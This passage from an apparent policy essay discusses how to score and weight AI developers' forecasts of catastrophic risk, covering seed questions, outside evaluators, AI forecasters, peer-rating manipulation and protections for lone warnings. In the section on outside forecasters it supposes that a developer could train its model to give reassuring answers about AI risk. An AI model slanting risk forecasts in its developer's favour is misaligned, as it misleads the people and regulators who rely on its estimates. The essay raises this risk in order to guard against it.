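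The best safeguard is to score named individuals rather than companies. Before the seed questions open, each company could nominate two people, its safety team could elect two more, and an outside body could pick another two at random from the senior technical staff. All six would answer both the seed questions and the target question, and send their answers to the outside body without showing their managers. The analyst would publish the spread within each company as well as the average. Each person's record would also follow them if they changed jobs.

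Employees may still fear for their careers if a high estimate leaks, and with only six forecasters a manager could often guess who gave it. Personal estimates also don't bind the company, so the board would have to commit in advance to using whatever combined figure its forecasters produce.

### Adding forecasters from outside

Outside forecasters have no product to protect, so adding them to the panel reduces the influence of self-interest. Superforecasters are the obvious choice, although they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. AI forecasters are now an alternative. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks their main advantage is that they can do research in half an hour that would take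 him a week. He says they sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much.

AI forecasters are cheap enough that an analyst could ask them hundreds of questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which one took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is reassuring about consistency, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

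Most AI forecasters run on a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software to guide the research, so they are not fully independent of the companies they would be used to judge. A developer could train its model, deliberately or by accident, to give reassuring answers about AI risk. Several forecasters built on one model may also share its mistakes, so an analyst should not treat their forecasts as independent. Using models from competing developers, and checking whether each favors its own developer, would reduce the problem but would not reveal a bias that all the models share.

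### Why developers should not rate one another

Peer ratings would avoid the need for seed questions. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by DeGroot, and Colson and Cooke accept that it sounds compelling, since experts know one another's work. But such ratings were a poor guide to performance in the six panels mentioned earlier, and a 2013 comparison by Aspinall and Cooke found the same.

Ratings would also be easy to manipulate among AI developers. Suppose A, B and C estimate a risk at 1%, 5% and 20%, and each rates the other two by dividing 100 points between them. A gives all its points to B, whose estimate is closer to its own than C's is. B gives all its points to A for the same reason, and C splits its points evenly. A and B each get half the weight and C gets none, so the pooled forecast is 3%. A and B could do this without conspiring or even being dishonest, because people naturally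 think better of the judgement of those who agree with them.

### Who would run the scheme?

Almost every safeguard above depends on outsiders who can look inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier developers, and let the government block risky training.

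Evaluators with that access could hold the sealed forecasts, run the tests and check which models a company has finished. They could also give independent forecasters the information they need without passing the company's secrets to rivals. The tripwire proposal described earlier would put AI evaluators in a similar position.

However, voluntary access is a weak basis for a scoring scheme. A company that invites evaluators in can limit what they see, and evaluators who hope to be invited back may be reluctant to publish bad news. Evaluators with access to Anthropic also can't check what OpenAI or Google has left out. A law could solve these problems by giving one public body the same access to every developer. That body would need its own budget, and it should write the seed questions, because a developer that helped choose them could favour subjects it knows well.

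### How far should the weights move a decision?

Even with every safeguard in place, the seeds would say only a little about who is right on catastrophe. An analyst can allow for this by mixing performance weights with equal weights:

weight_i = λ × performance weight_i + (1 − λ)/n

The number λ (lambda) runs from 0, which gives a plain average, to 1, which gives full performance weights. For the three developers, the results are:

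| λ | A's weight | B's weight | C's weight | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.7% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 27% | 25% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 5.0% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 14% | 8% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.006% | 1.3% |

An analyst can set λ to the probability that skill on the seeds carries over to the target. One who thinks this as likely as not would use 0.5 and get about 5%. The 2022 tournament showed no clear link between accuracy and risk estimates, so there is little reason to go higher. The analyst should fix λ before anyone sees the catastrophe estimates, since otherwise people could argue for whichever value gives the answer they want.

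Partial weighting also limits the damage from dishonesty. If A understated its estimate by four percentage points, the pooled forecast would fall by 2.5 points with λ at 0.5, compared with 3.7 under full performance weights.

### The lone warning

Full performance weights would leave almost no influence to C, the only developer that thinks the danger is large. That matters more when ignoring a correct warning is far worse than heeding a false one. A rule to stop when the risk exceeds 1% makes sense under that condition, specifically if a catastrophe would be about 100 times as bad as the delay needed to prevent it.

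To go ahead under a 1% limit, the others would have to be at least 95% sure that C's 20% estimate is wrong, even if they saw no other risk. C's poor score on ten seed questions can't justify that much confidence, because the questions tested its ranges for benchmark scores and similar quantities. C may also have seen something in its own models that the others have not.

Protecting lone warnings creates the opposite danger, that a developer that had fallen behind could exaggerate the risk to stop its rivals. With λ at 0.5, C could raise the pooled forecast from 5% to about 17% by saying 90% instead of 20%. Taking the median of the three estimates would prevent this, because the median is B's 5% whether C says 20% or 90%. But the size of C's estimate would then have no effect as long as it was above B's, even if C's warning was sincere.

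It would be better to handle warnings separately from the calculation of the pooled forecast. Any developer whose estimate was, say, ten times the pooled forecast could trigger a review. It would have to show its evidence to the outside evaluators, and other developers would wait a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, for the findings. A developer with no evidence could therefore delay its rivals only briefly. The review would do little for a warning based on a general argument about smarter-than-human systems, since evaluators may have no evidence to confirm or refute it.

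### Scores without weights

Scores could also serve as an entry requirement. Developers that passed a calibration test would count equally, and the rest would not count. This is simple, but the result depends heavily on the pass mark. A pass mark of 0.05 would admit only A and give a forecast of 1%, while 0.01 would also admit B and give 3%. Colson and Cooke stress that the p-value in the classical model is meant to measure support, not to accept or reject experts.

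An entry requirement makes more sense if it applies only to reassuring estimates. A developer would need a good record before the others relied on its claim that the risk was below the limit, but an estimate above the limit would count whatever the developer's record. In the example, all three developers would count, because A has passed and the other two put the risk above 1%. If A had failed, the forecast would rise from 8.7% to 12.5%. The rule deliberately biases the forecast towards caution, so nobody should present it as the panel's best estimate.

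The third option is to publish the scores as feedback and leave the estimates unweighted. Developers would learn where their ranges were too narrow, and members of a pact could question a confident colleague about past mistakes. Developers would have less reason to cheat, but still some, since Witkowski and colleagues point out that people also compete for a place on a leaderboard. Publishing each developer's reasoning next to its forecasts would also help. De Neufville argues that decision-makers can do little with a probability unless they know why the outcome is likely and what would change it.

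People can ignore scores that are published only as feedback. A company that wants to go ahead could cite a rival's bad score when the rival is worried and leave it out when the rival is not. Still, publishing scores without weighting estimates by them does the least harm if the seed questions turn out to measure the wrong skill. Companies in a pact could do this for several years before deciding whether the scores should carry any weight.
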